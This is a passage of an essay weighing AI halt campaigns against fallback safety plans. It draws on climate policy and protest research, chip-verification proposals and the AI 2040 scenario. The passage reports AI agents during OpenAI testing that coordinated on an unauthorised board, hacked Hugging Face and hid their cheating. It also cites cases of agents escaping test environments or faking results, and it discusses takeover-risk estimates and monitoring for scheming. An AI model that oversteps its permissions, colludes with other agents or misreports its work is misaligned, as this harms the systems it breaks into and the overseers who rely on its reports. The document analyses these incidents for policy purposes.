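| 320 policy graduates, social security tax | 64% | 54% |

Any one of the three smallest drops could be due to chance, but all eight go the same way. The number of options does not seem to be the cause, because support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the researchers paired it with the retirement savings plan instead of the green default. The effect ran in only one direction, since people who considered the tax first were just as likely to support the green default.

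The results for the policy graduates are the most relevant to AI, since officials and their advisers will decide whether to seek a halt. The group was 641 former students of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. They showed the effect despite their training, and even rated the green default as slightly more effective than the tax, although it would do much less to cut emissions.

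In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the green default first. The researchers tried two remedies. Support for the tax rose to 72% when they told people that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73% when they explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. The first remedy hardly changed support for the default itself, which went from 82% to 79%.

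That result favours plan authors who say plainly that their fallbacks are not enough. But the participants made hypothetical choices just after reading the warning, whereas a minister may have read it months before deciding, or not at all.

These percentages measure support for a policy, not its chance of becoming law. In the first experiment, the green default reduced support for the tax by about 22%. If a fallback plan reduced the chance of a halt by the same proportion, a 10% chance would fall to 7.8%. That loss of 2.2 points would be enough for the plan to do net harm in the break-even model's pessimistic example, but far too small in the optimistic one.

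### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

Experiments on the larger climate fallbacks give less consistent results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR)*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults and gave some of them information about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. People who read about carbon removal in general saw climate change as less of a threat, which made them less supportive of mitigation policies. This is an indirect effect, so it does not show how far total support fell.

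The same four researchers, Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, later tested whether such results depend on how a text describes the technology. Some earlier experiments had found less support for mitigation, some more, and some no change. CLOSUP, a University of Michigan policy centre, summarises two experiments and gives the conclusion in its title: *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

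In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk and her colleagues (2016) gave German participants €10 each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. Participants who first read a basic text about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average. Those who read the same text plus an account of solar geoengineering and its benefits and risks bought 4.6, and a control group that read a longer text about climate change alone bought 4.2.

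Differences of that size could be due to chance. The increase became statistically significant, at about 0.8 offsets, only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as education and how strongly people felt obliged to reduce emissions. That adjustment is questionable because participants reported several of the attitudes it included after reading the texts, which might have changed them. The team also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for rushing. The evidence that geoengineering makes people more generous is therefore weak. There is better evidence against a large drop, because the margins of error around the first two averages allow a fall of only about 3%.

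*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a much larger experiment, with about 340,000 people on Facebook. It tested whether messages about geoengineering or carbon removal changed people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The messages had almost no effect in either direction, except when they came from extreme messengers or framed the subject in extreme ways.

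Other researchers used group games in which players lose out if they fail to prevent a simulated climate disaster. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, 2022) found that players invested more in mitigation on average when they could also use geoengineering. Game theorists had suggested one way this could happen among countries. A government that fears someone else's geoengineering has an extra reason to cut emissions and make it unnecessary.

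In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline made one player in each group the policymaker and the others citizens. The citizens kept contributing to mitigation even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected moral hazard, meaning that citizens would contribute less if geoengineering was used, so they did not use it, and everyone ended up worse off.

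### Why do the results differ?

Part of the answer may be that learning about a fallback differs from being able to choose it. In the first carbon tax experiment, both groups read about the green default and rated it. The only difference was that one group could also pass it, and that group supported the tax less. Merk's participants learned about geoengineering but could not vote for it. If this explanation is right, a fallback plan on a researcher's website should do less harm to a halt than a safety-testing bill that legislators can pass immediately. The games complicate this explanation because players could use geoengineering and still did not cut back on prevention. However, they also faced a loss within the game, which might have kept their attention on preventing it.

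People's feelings about a fallback probably matter too. Carbon removal sounds like cleaning up, and in the 2017 survey it made climate change seem less threatening. Spraying particles into the stratosphere sounds dangerous, and in Merk's experiment 42% of the people who read about it said they were more alarmed about climate change, while only 3% said they were less alarmed. But people whose alarm had not changed also bought more offsets, so alarm about the climate does not fully explain the purchases. Merk and her colleagues suspected that people feared geoengineering itself and cut emissions to avoid needing it. Consistent with this, people who thought it mostly ineffective or opposed research on it bought more offsets, but so did people who accepted the research.

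AI fallbacks vary in the same way. A law requiring safety tests resembles the green default because it sounds responsible and costs voters little. Handing the remaining safety work to AI systems is closer to solar geoengineering. A minister who learned that this was the plan if there were no halt might want a halt more. But no climate experiment tests that, and a company could make a handoff sound much more comforting.

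Climate writers also rank their options, as tiered AI safety plans do. *Doubling down on emissions reductions* (Peeters, 2025) argues that relying on adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering deters people from cutting emissions. It still keeps a place for some of them: urgent emission cuts come first, carbon removal is for past emissions and those that are hardest to avoid, and solar geoengineering should be avoided or, at worst, relied on as little as possible. So someone can believe that fallbacks crowd out the main demand and still publish a ranking, provided that it limits what each fallback is for.

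### What do radicals do for moderates?

Research on protest examines how a movement's most extreme wing, its *radical flank*, affects its more moderate groups. The radical flank may help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by giving the whole movement a bad name.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the group with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

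Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among those who had not. An experiment on animal rights produced a similar gap. Both gaps are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

Radical aims did not have this effect. Participants who read about a group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year supported the moderates no more than those who read about a group that wanted a 15-year phase-out. This result matters more for AI than the main one, because most halt campaigns make radical demands by conventional means. ControlAI briefs legislators, for example, and MIRI drafts treaties. If AI resembles climate change in this respect, their demands will do little to make a slowdown look moderate.

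A group's aims did affect its own support. In the animal rights experiment, a group that wanted to end all use of animals for food got much less support than one that wanted better conditions on farms. But participants rated the radical group before they had heard of the moderate one, so these experiments could not detect how a moderate group affects support for a radical one, which is the effect halt advocates fear.

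Other work mostly has the same gap. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave invented newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. In the British experiment, about a protest over a university's catering, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In the American experiment, about fracking, it instead lowered support for the radicals. The study compared movements with and without radicals, but testing whether fallback plans weaken a halt campaign would require comparing movements with and without moderates.

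### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the blockade. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within about two weeks.

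The survey had no comparison group of people unexposed to the protests. People who start to notice one climate group may be noticing climate news in general, and the COP27 summit took place at the same time. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an account of the same survey, attributes a rise in support for climate policies largely to coverage of the summit. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, conclude that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

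*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports another experiment, which did not find the effect. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger losses for more extreme protests. A moderate group gained nothing. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a milder result from 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Extreme protests damaged the activists' image, but the researchers found no sign that the protests reduced support for the wider movement.

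*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage in Germany of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations. The study used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of Last Generation rose over a 30-day period, news articles and commenters at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while commenters at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. These patterns did not hold over longer periods.

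The British case also shows that a group can be unpopular without setting back its cause. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public against the country's climate targets, and that it had forced politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. In March 2025 the group announced an end to its disruptive protests, claiming it had won its demand to stop new licences. Friends of the Earth and other milder groups campaigned throughout, so their presence did not prevent that outcome. But the demand was far narrower than an end to oil, and we can't tell from one case what the protests contributed.

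### What carries over to AI?

The advice about order and honesty seems the safest to borrow. Plan authors who want to protect support for a halt or a slowdown should put that demand first, state beside each fallback how much risk would remain, and repeat the warning whenever the fallback comes up for a decision. In the carbon tax experiment, such a warning barely reduced support for the milder measure.

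That warning is harder to write for AI. The green default's effect was small and fairly well understood, so the researchers could state it as a fact. Nobody knows how well AI fallbacks would work. Greenblatt and MIRI would give a minister very different estimates, and a minister who dislikes both a halt and the idea of extinction could choose the more comfortable one. The geoengineering game is also an imperfect comparison, because its fallback was designed to make everyone better off. Players who refused it were therefore making a mistake, which isn't true of a halt advocate who opposes a fallback that does not work.

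AI policy also depends on far fewer people than climate policy does. An average drop of 15 points among hundreds of survey participants is weak evidence of what Moskovitz will fund or what two presidents will agree to. One donor might not react at all, while another might move a whole grant. These people also tend to know the subject better than the participants and to hear both sides' arguments many times, which might make them harder to sway, though the policy graduates are a reason not to count on that.

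A small effect could matter more for a halt than for climate policy because of timing. A country that rejects a carbon tax this year can pass one later, though some extra warming will result. After an accident, there might be only a few months in which enough governments would agree to a halt, and MIRI's drafters fear that monitoring will become impossible if governments wait too long. The German flank effects lasted weeks, and the surveys and experiments mostly measured reactions within minutes. Such a brief shift in opinion would hardly matter over decades of climate policy, but it could decide a vote on a halt if the vote took place during the shift.

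## Can work on fallback plans make a halt easier to reach?

The climate experiments mostly tested for ways a fallback might do harm, but fallback work could also help a halt campaign. It can produce evidence of danger and ways to check for cheating, and it can give governments practice at restricting AI.

### Evidence of danger

Governments are unlikely to stop a profitable industry before something has visibly gone wrong. Safety researchers who work on fallbacks know how to test models and investigate their behaviour, so they are often the ones who can show what went wrong and how badly.

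In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share code. Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, who wrote Plans A to E.

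About 1,200 of some 10,000 agents had joined an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, whereas Cotra had at first assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported his testimony that the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating.

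Most politicians who reacted asked for much less than a halt. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, a Democrat and a Republican in the House cited the incident when they introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" for their models. Another Republican said it showed why the federal centre that tests AI needed more resources. In September Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

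The incident also gave halt campaigners an example to cite. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American superintelligence bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, begins its list of recent discoveries with AI models getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several AI company employees supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), though many Democrats want milder rules.

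It is hard to say how much of this the investigators caused. OpenAI had disclosed the breach a month before the investigators published their report, and the kill-switch bill also came before it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a public warning. The investigators' clearest contribution was to make the incident harder to dismiss as a few stray programs.

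Painter testified alongside two others who work on safety, Kokotajlo of the *AI 2040* project and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots". But the hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

Cotra fears that future agents will cover their tracks better, so that nobody gets such a clear warning again before it is too late. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

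### Tools for checking compliance

A slowdown and a halt both depend on knowing who has advanced chips and what they are doing with them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, including MIRI's draft and a plan by Miotti and colleagues. They found that the proposals overlap heavily:

| Tool | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
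|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Monitoring of where AI researchers work | 2 |
| Gathering chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

MIRI's draft includes both of the rare tools at the bottom, so a slowdown that used only the popular ones would leave part of the preparation for MIRI's halt undone.

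Enforcing a halt would also require finding much smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower. Tools far too weak to enforce that rule could be enough for a slowdown that limited only the largest training runs.

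Whistleblowers and sales records can help find the rest, but they leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. When it searched public sources for the sites that house the chips, looking only for large facilities, it located 15% of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement as dangerous training needs less computing power. Tracking new chips should keep working longer, because so few factories can make them. If that is right, even a modest slowdown would help a later halt by having chips registered as they leave the factory, so that inspectors would not have to search for them afterwards.

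In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten kinds of check that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its limits on chip exports. In one of them, trusted servers at known locations measure how long a chip takes to respond, which reveals roughly where it is. They rate this method's effectiveness as high, but rate their two checks on what customers do with computing power only "low" and "medium". An inspector enforcing a halt would need to know both where chips are and what they are used for.

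Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could serve as a trial for tools that a broader AI agreement might need. A 2026 case shows why a trial would be useful. American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment actually runs. They also warn that the American export agency has too little money and outdated technology.

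Using export controls to practise for a treaty is awkward, however, because the United States uses them against China, whose cooperation a halt would need. Washington tightened its chip restrictions again days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. A location check that Chinese officials associate with those restrictions may be harder to get into a treaty, even if it works.

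The technology is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the part of MIRI's proposal that is perhaps hardest to police. It argues that detailed verification proposals make discussion of agreements more concrete, but acknowledges that they could also help people evade the rules.

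### Practice at pausing

Grace (2026) argues in *AI pause* for pausing as soon as possible, partly because a first pause would make later ones easier. Many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible, and an actual pause would show them that it can be done. It would also build the machinery for the next one. She thinks nobody should attempt something so important for the first time when it matters most.

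One reader replied that practice doesn't always help. Countries gained scientific knowledge from the Covid-19 pandemic, but their restrictions may have left people less willing to accept new ones. Another reader thought the comparison was weak because lockdowns disrupted everyone's lives, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research.

One reader replied instead that pausing too early could make governments less willing to pause again. If one country paused while the risk was low, China might catch up, and powerful opponents could say, probably correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce immediate danger. The reader was about 50–50 on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely. Karnofsky had a similar doubt in 2023, writing in *We're Not Ready* that he would pause the whole world if it were up to him, but was less sure that a partial pause was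 good.

Waiting could also make a halt harder to achieve and enforce. AI that can do most human work will be worth far more money than today's models, so companies will fight harder to keep developing it. It may also let a small group do research that once took a large team, which would make secret projects harder to find. But if AI starts to take many people's jobs, public anger might outweigh both problems.

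A short pause doesn't reliably lead to a long one. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 post that opposes such a pause, distinguishes moratoriums that ended quickly from those that governments later turned into lasting bans. Its examples of moratoriums that ended quickly include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

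The United States got some practice at restricting AI in 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns. Some of Grace's readers took this as evidence that the government could also stop AI development quickly if it wanted to. Others pointed out that it had restricted only the release of models. One thought restricting release was roughly neutral for safety, because it slightly weakened the incentive to develop AI but greatly reduced outsiders' ability to examine it. The export controls gave officials no experience of stopping a training run, which a halt would require.

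A slowdown would give regulators more relevant experience, especially if it included safety tests. In *Debate series*, an online debate from 2023, one participant suggested combining a limit on training compute with tests. Under this proposal, selected laboratories could exceed the limit for alignment experiments if they met strict safety conditions. Regulators who had run such a system would already know how to enforce a compute limit and decide on exceptions. Governments would face those decisions again if they had to judge when to lift a halt.

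Trump and Xi took a smaller step in September, when they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Such a channel would fit an early stage of MIRI's route to a halt.

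Progress has been slow, though. In mid-November, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working yet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, so the channel could become a substitute for limits.

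### Cotra's case for open research

Cotra argues that if outsiders could see how companies build AI, they would learn which practices are frightening in time to stop them. She was responding to *AI 2040*, in which the slowdown relies on the United States and China letting each other see nearly all their AI research.

She compares that with METR's recent attempt to report on the risks inside AI companies. METR had to decide in advance which facts mattered and show how each question related to misalignment, which left little room to discover dangers nobody had thought of. Companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When more people saw the findings, they raised many new considerations.

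With open research, many more people could look for problems from the start, including scientists at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault. Once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check for it very easily by looking at the research. A halt campaign might then be able to say exactly what governments should stop and why.

Cotra concedes that this would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors, which METR is working on.

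Openness could also make a halt harder to enforce, because MIRI's draft depends on keeping better training methods from spreading. If thousands of researchers in many countries had already studied those methods under a slowdown, they would still know them during a later halt. Letting only a limited number of inspectors see everything would reduce this risk, but would also allow less of the wide discussion that Cotra wants.

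### Is research what a halt lacks?

A halt advocate can accept all of this and still say that governments lack the will to act, not the knowledge. MIRI's draft has been public since November 2025, and no government has taken it up. One of Grace's readers listed the usual steps: win support, work out the details, start negotiations, start again when the first round fails, and wait perhaps two years for the agreement to take effect. The reader thought campaigners were several years into the first two steps, with a long way still to go.

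Better verification could change some votes. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Senator Gary Peters worried that slowing down alone would put the United States at a disadvantage. An agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would address that concern. Companies have put similar conditions on stopping. A protest organiser quoted Anthropic as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other laboratories verifiably did the same.

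Verification would not persuade someone who wants to win the race. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have been using the word as a new name for AI in general, but he also said he would not rein it in. The Hugging Face incident was public by then, and METR had published its findings a month earlier.

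Evidence of danger can even speed up development. A politician who hears that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten a country may conclude that his own country should have it first. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators responded to AI's benefits and risks by recommending at least $32 billion over three years for development and safeguards. Congress did little about development or safeguards. Evidence probably helps a halt most when it shows that developers cannot control their own systems, since a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI it cannot control. The Hugging Face investigation provided this kind of evidence, whereas a test showing only that a model is good at hacking might make generals want the model.

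Safety work can also make AI products easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots pleasant and useful. Work that stops agents from breaking into other companies' computers could likewise make agents easier to sell. Customers would be safer, but companies would earn more money to spend on stronger models, and the Senate would hear about fewer alarming incidents. Fixing the visible faults could therefore remove pressure for a halt while leaving the deeper problem unsolved. Halt advocates still should not want incidents to continue, since one of them might be the catastrophe they hope to prevent.

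### Which fallback work also serves a halt?

How much a piece of work helps a halt depends mainly on whether anyone would still need it after development stopped, or could use it to bring that about. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Work | Use for a halt | Use without a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and inspection | high: governments need it to enforce the halt | enforces a slowdown or export controls |
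| Protecting model weights | high: prevents thieves from developing stolen models | preserves a developer's lead |
| Investigating incidents | high before a halt, if the findings are public | shows developers what to fix |
| Long-term alignment research | high: governments need it before they can safely lift the halt | may finish too late |
| Opening research to outsiders | mixed: reveals dangers but spreads methods | exposes careless development |
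| Monitoring models for scheming | some, because people would still use existing models | central to Plans C and D |
| Planning a handoff to AI systems | very little | central to Plans C and D |
| Helping one company or country stay ahead | none, and may make rivals less willing to stop | gains lead time |

The last two kinds of work are useful almost only if there is no halt, as is advice on how a company should use a lead of a few months. They might prevent a catastrophe in that case, but they don't make a halt more likely, so a donor who fears crowding out has the most reason to worry about them. Chip tracking is much easier for either side to support. In the break-even model, it could lower the risk if there is no halt and also raise the chance of getting one.

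People and organisations are harder to sort in this way. Greenblatt wrote Plans C and D, and he also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Researchers learn to recognise scheming by studying how to work safely with models that might be scheming. If donors stopped paying for that research because it is mostly useful if there is no halt, fewer people might be able to investigate the next incident.

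## Why does AI 2040 recommend a capped slowdown over a shutdown?

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in July 2026. It is the most detailed plan so far that puts a coordinated slowdown first. The group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast a race to superintelligence that goes badly, and critics complained that it lacked advice on what governments should do instead. The group responded with a story set between 2027 and 2040, in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and more than a dozen supplements on how that would work.

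AI 2040 is a story in which American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the authors chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

AI 2040 recommends Plan A, its capped slowdown, over Plan S, its full shutdown, mainly because it predicts that a shutdown would break down before it solved anything.

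### From a stop to superintelligence

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the new president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts because its leaders also fear losing control of AI and, since they are behind in the race, prefer an enforced tie to continuing it.

The deal begins by pausing all new training runs while the two governments find out who has the chips. People can keep using existing models, and inspectors install devices in data centres to check that nobody is training new ones. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips declare them first. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than about 2,800. That threshold is about 175 times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but for its first year Plan A would still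 look much like the halt that MIRI wants.

The two governments would then take joint control of the chip supply. Only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Factories would sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries watching. Owners of existing chips would move them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect.

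Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman is more sceptical. He points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule by the project's own assessment.

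Most other countries join by the end of 2029, and development resumes in 2030 under an agreed cap on how capable AI systems may be. The United States and China raise the cap together, at the same rate. The same companies still train and sell the models, but they must use monitored data centres and publish nearly all their research. Because the algorithms are public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

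Most of the progress under the cap comes from adding computing power. AI 2040 prefers this to inventing better algorithms because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. Romeo Dean, who led the work on verification, first hoped that compulsory publication would itself discourage companies from inventing algorithms that their rivals could copy. According to a reader who had interviewed him, he later accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

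In the economic boom that follows, output grows by about 50% in 2032, and the government uses fees on computing power and robots to pay every American adult a dividend of $45,000, which rises to about $1 million a year by 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that 50% growth in a year is realistic, and the authors say they are unsure of their economic model. The boom also has a political purpose because, as thezvi describes the authors' reasoning, a deal lasts longer if people keep getting something out of it.

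In AI 2040's scenario, AI matches the top human experts in every field in 2035, and the cap stops rising for about five years. The systems work under strict supervision and do much of the research on alignment. By 2040, researchers understand alignment well enough to trust AI systems with important institutions, and a careful move to superintelligence begins. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived about ten years earlier, in 2030 according to the AI Futures Project's announcement or early 2031 according to the scenario's chapter on the race. Even in this success story, the authors write, Plan A works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time".

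### Plan S and the lesser plans

Plan S also begins with a new president and a Chinese government willing to agree. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models stay available, and people can use them about twice as much as before because the chips once used for training can now run them.

By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and all its advanced chip factories. Secret projects start in many places. But AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows to at most a tenth of its earlier speed.

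The plans below Plan A need less cooperation. Their letters roughly follow Greenblatt's ranking of 2025, with an extra tier for domestic regulation. In the table, "time to react" means the time between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take over the world:

| Plan | What happens | Time to react | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
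| A | The United States and China slow down together | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI work and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The United States regulates its own companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
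| S | Governments halt development indefinitely | not given | not given | counted under "other" |

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made the estimates of time and takeover, assuming that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The last column gives the range of estimates from five authors, all of whom think Plan D is the most likely.

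Plan A is still dangerous by its authors' own estimates. They individually put its chance of avoiding a takeover at 70% to 81%, so even the most optimistic estimate implies a 19% risk. That is well over twice the 7% risk that Greenblatt estimated for his own Plan A in 2025.

AI 2040 leaves out the numbers a halt advocate would most like to see, those for Plan S. It says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and one of its authors said the same in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. It also grants that Plan S is simpler, which makes it harder for well-meaning officials to get wrong.

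One reader illustrated why that matters by imagining an ordinary year under Plan A. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and several rivals have copied the method by the time it speaks to its Indian counterpart. The reader thought such a system might halve the speed of algorithmic progress at best, and was much more confident that governments could control chips and factories. Greenblatt, who takes the opposite view of Plan A's complexity, thinks monitoring and openness would achieve a good deal even if governments did the rest badly.

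The AI 2040 team has also proposed less ambitious measures. In August they wrote that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and build up to an international deal. Among other options, they suggested that companies reserve perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research that outsiders can examine, and automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September that the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research, and that cutting this to something like 10% would slow the race considerably. None of these measures needs China's consent, so they resemble Plan C+ more than Plan A.

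### How long would a deal last?

AI 2040 expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse within about a decade. Alexander gives two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Plan A might not last either. Friedman reports that AI 2040 gives it roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, and a deal would have a 52% chance of lasting ten years, a 20% chance of lasting 25 and a 4% chance of lasting 50. The yearly risk may fall as governments get used to an agreement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But if the odds are anything like these, a plan that needs a deal to last ten years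 has a much better chance than one that needs it to last fifty.

Friedman doubts that monitoring would help much with this. Inspectors can detect whether a country has broken the rules, but they cannot give it a reason to stay once its leaders, technology and relative power have changed. He also thinks Washington would reject the terms that would attract China. Under Plan A, China's share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 8% to 20%, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. A shutdown would avoid that transfer, but China would have to accept staying far behind in chips and would get only the end of the race in return.

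The choice also depends on how much safer the world would be when a deal ended. During a shutdown, alignment researchers would have only the old models to study, as opponents of a pause argued in 2023. So if the shutdown failed after ten years, the race would restart from about the same place. Under Plan A, researchers would have spent those years studying stronger systems and getting useful work out of them. One author told readers that a deal brings much less benefit if it neither advances AI much nor uses it heavily.

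Some readers thought AI 2040 undervalued the extra time a shutdown would give. One hoped that in a hundred years the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now, which would make restarting AI development much safer. Another wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, because alignment might be too hard for people as they are.

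An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence that far would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly, and that smarter people might race harder. A deal has about a 7% chance of lasting 40 years under the constant-risk assumption. So the reader's plan needs either a much more durable treaty or a smaller group of enhanced researchers who could finish sooner.

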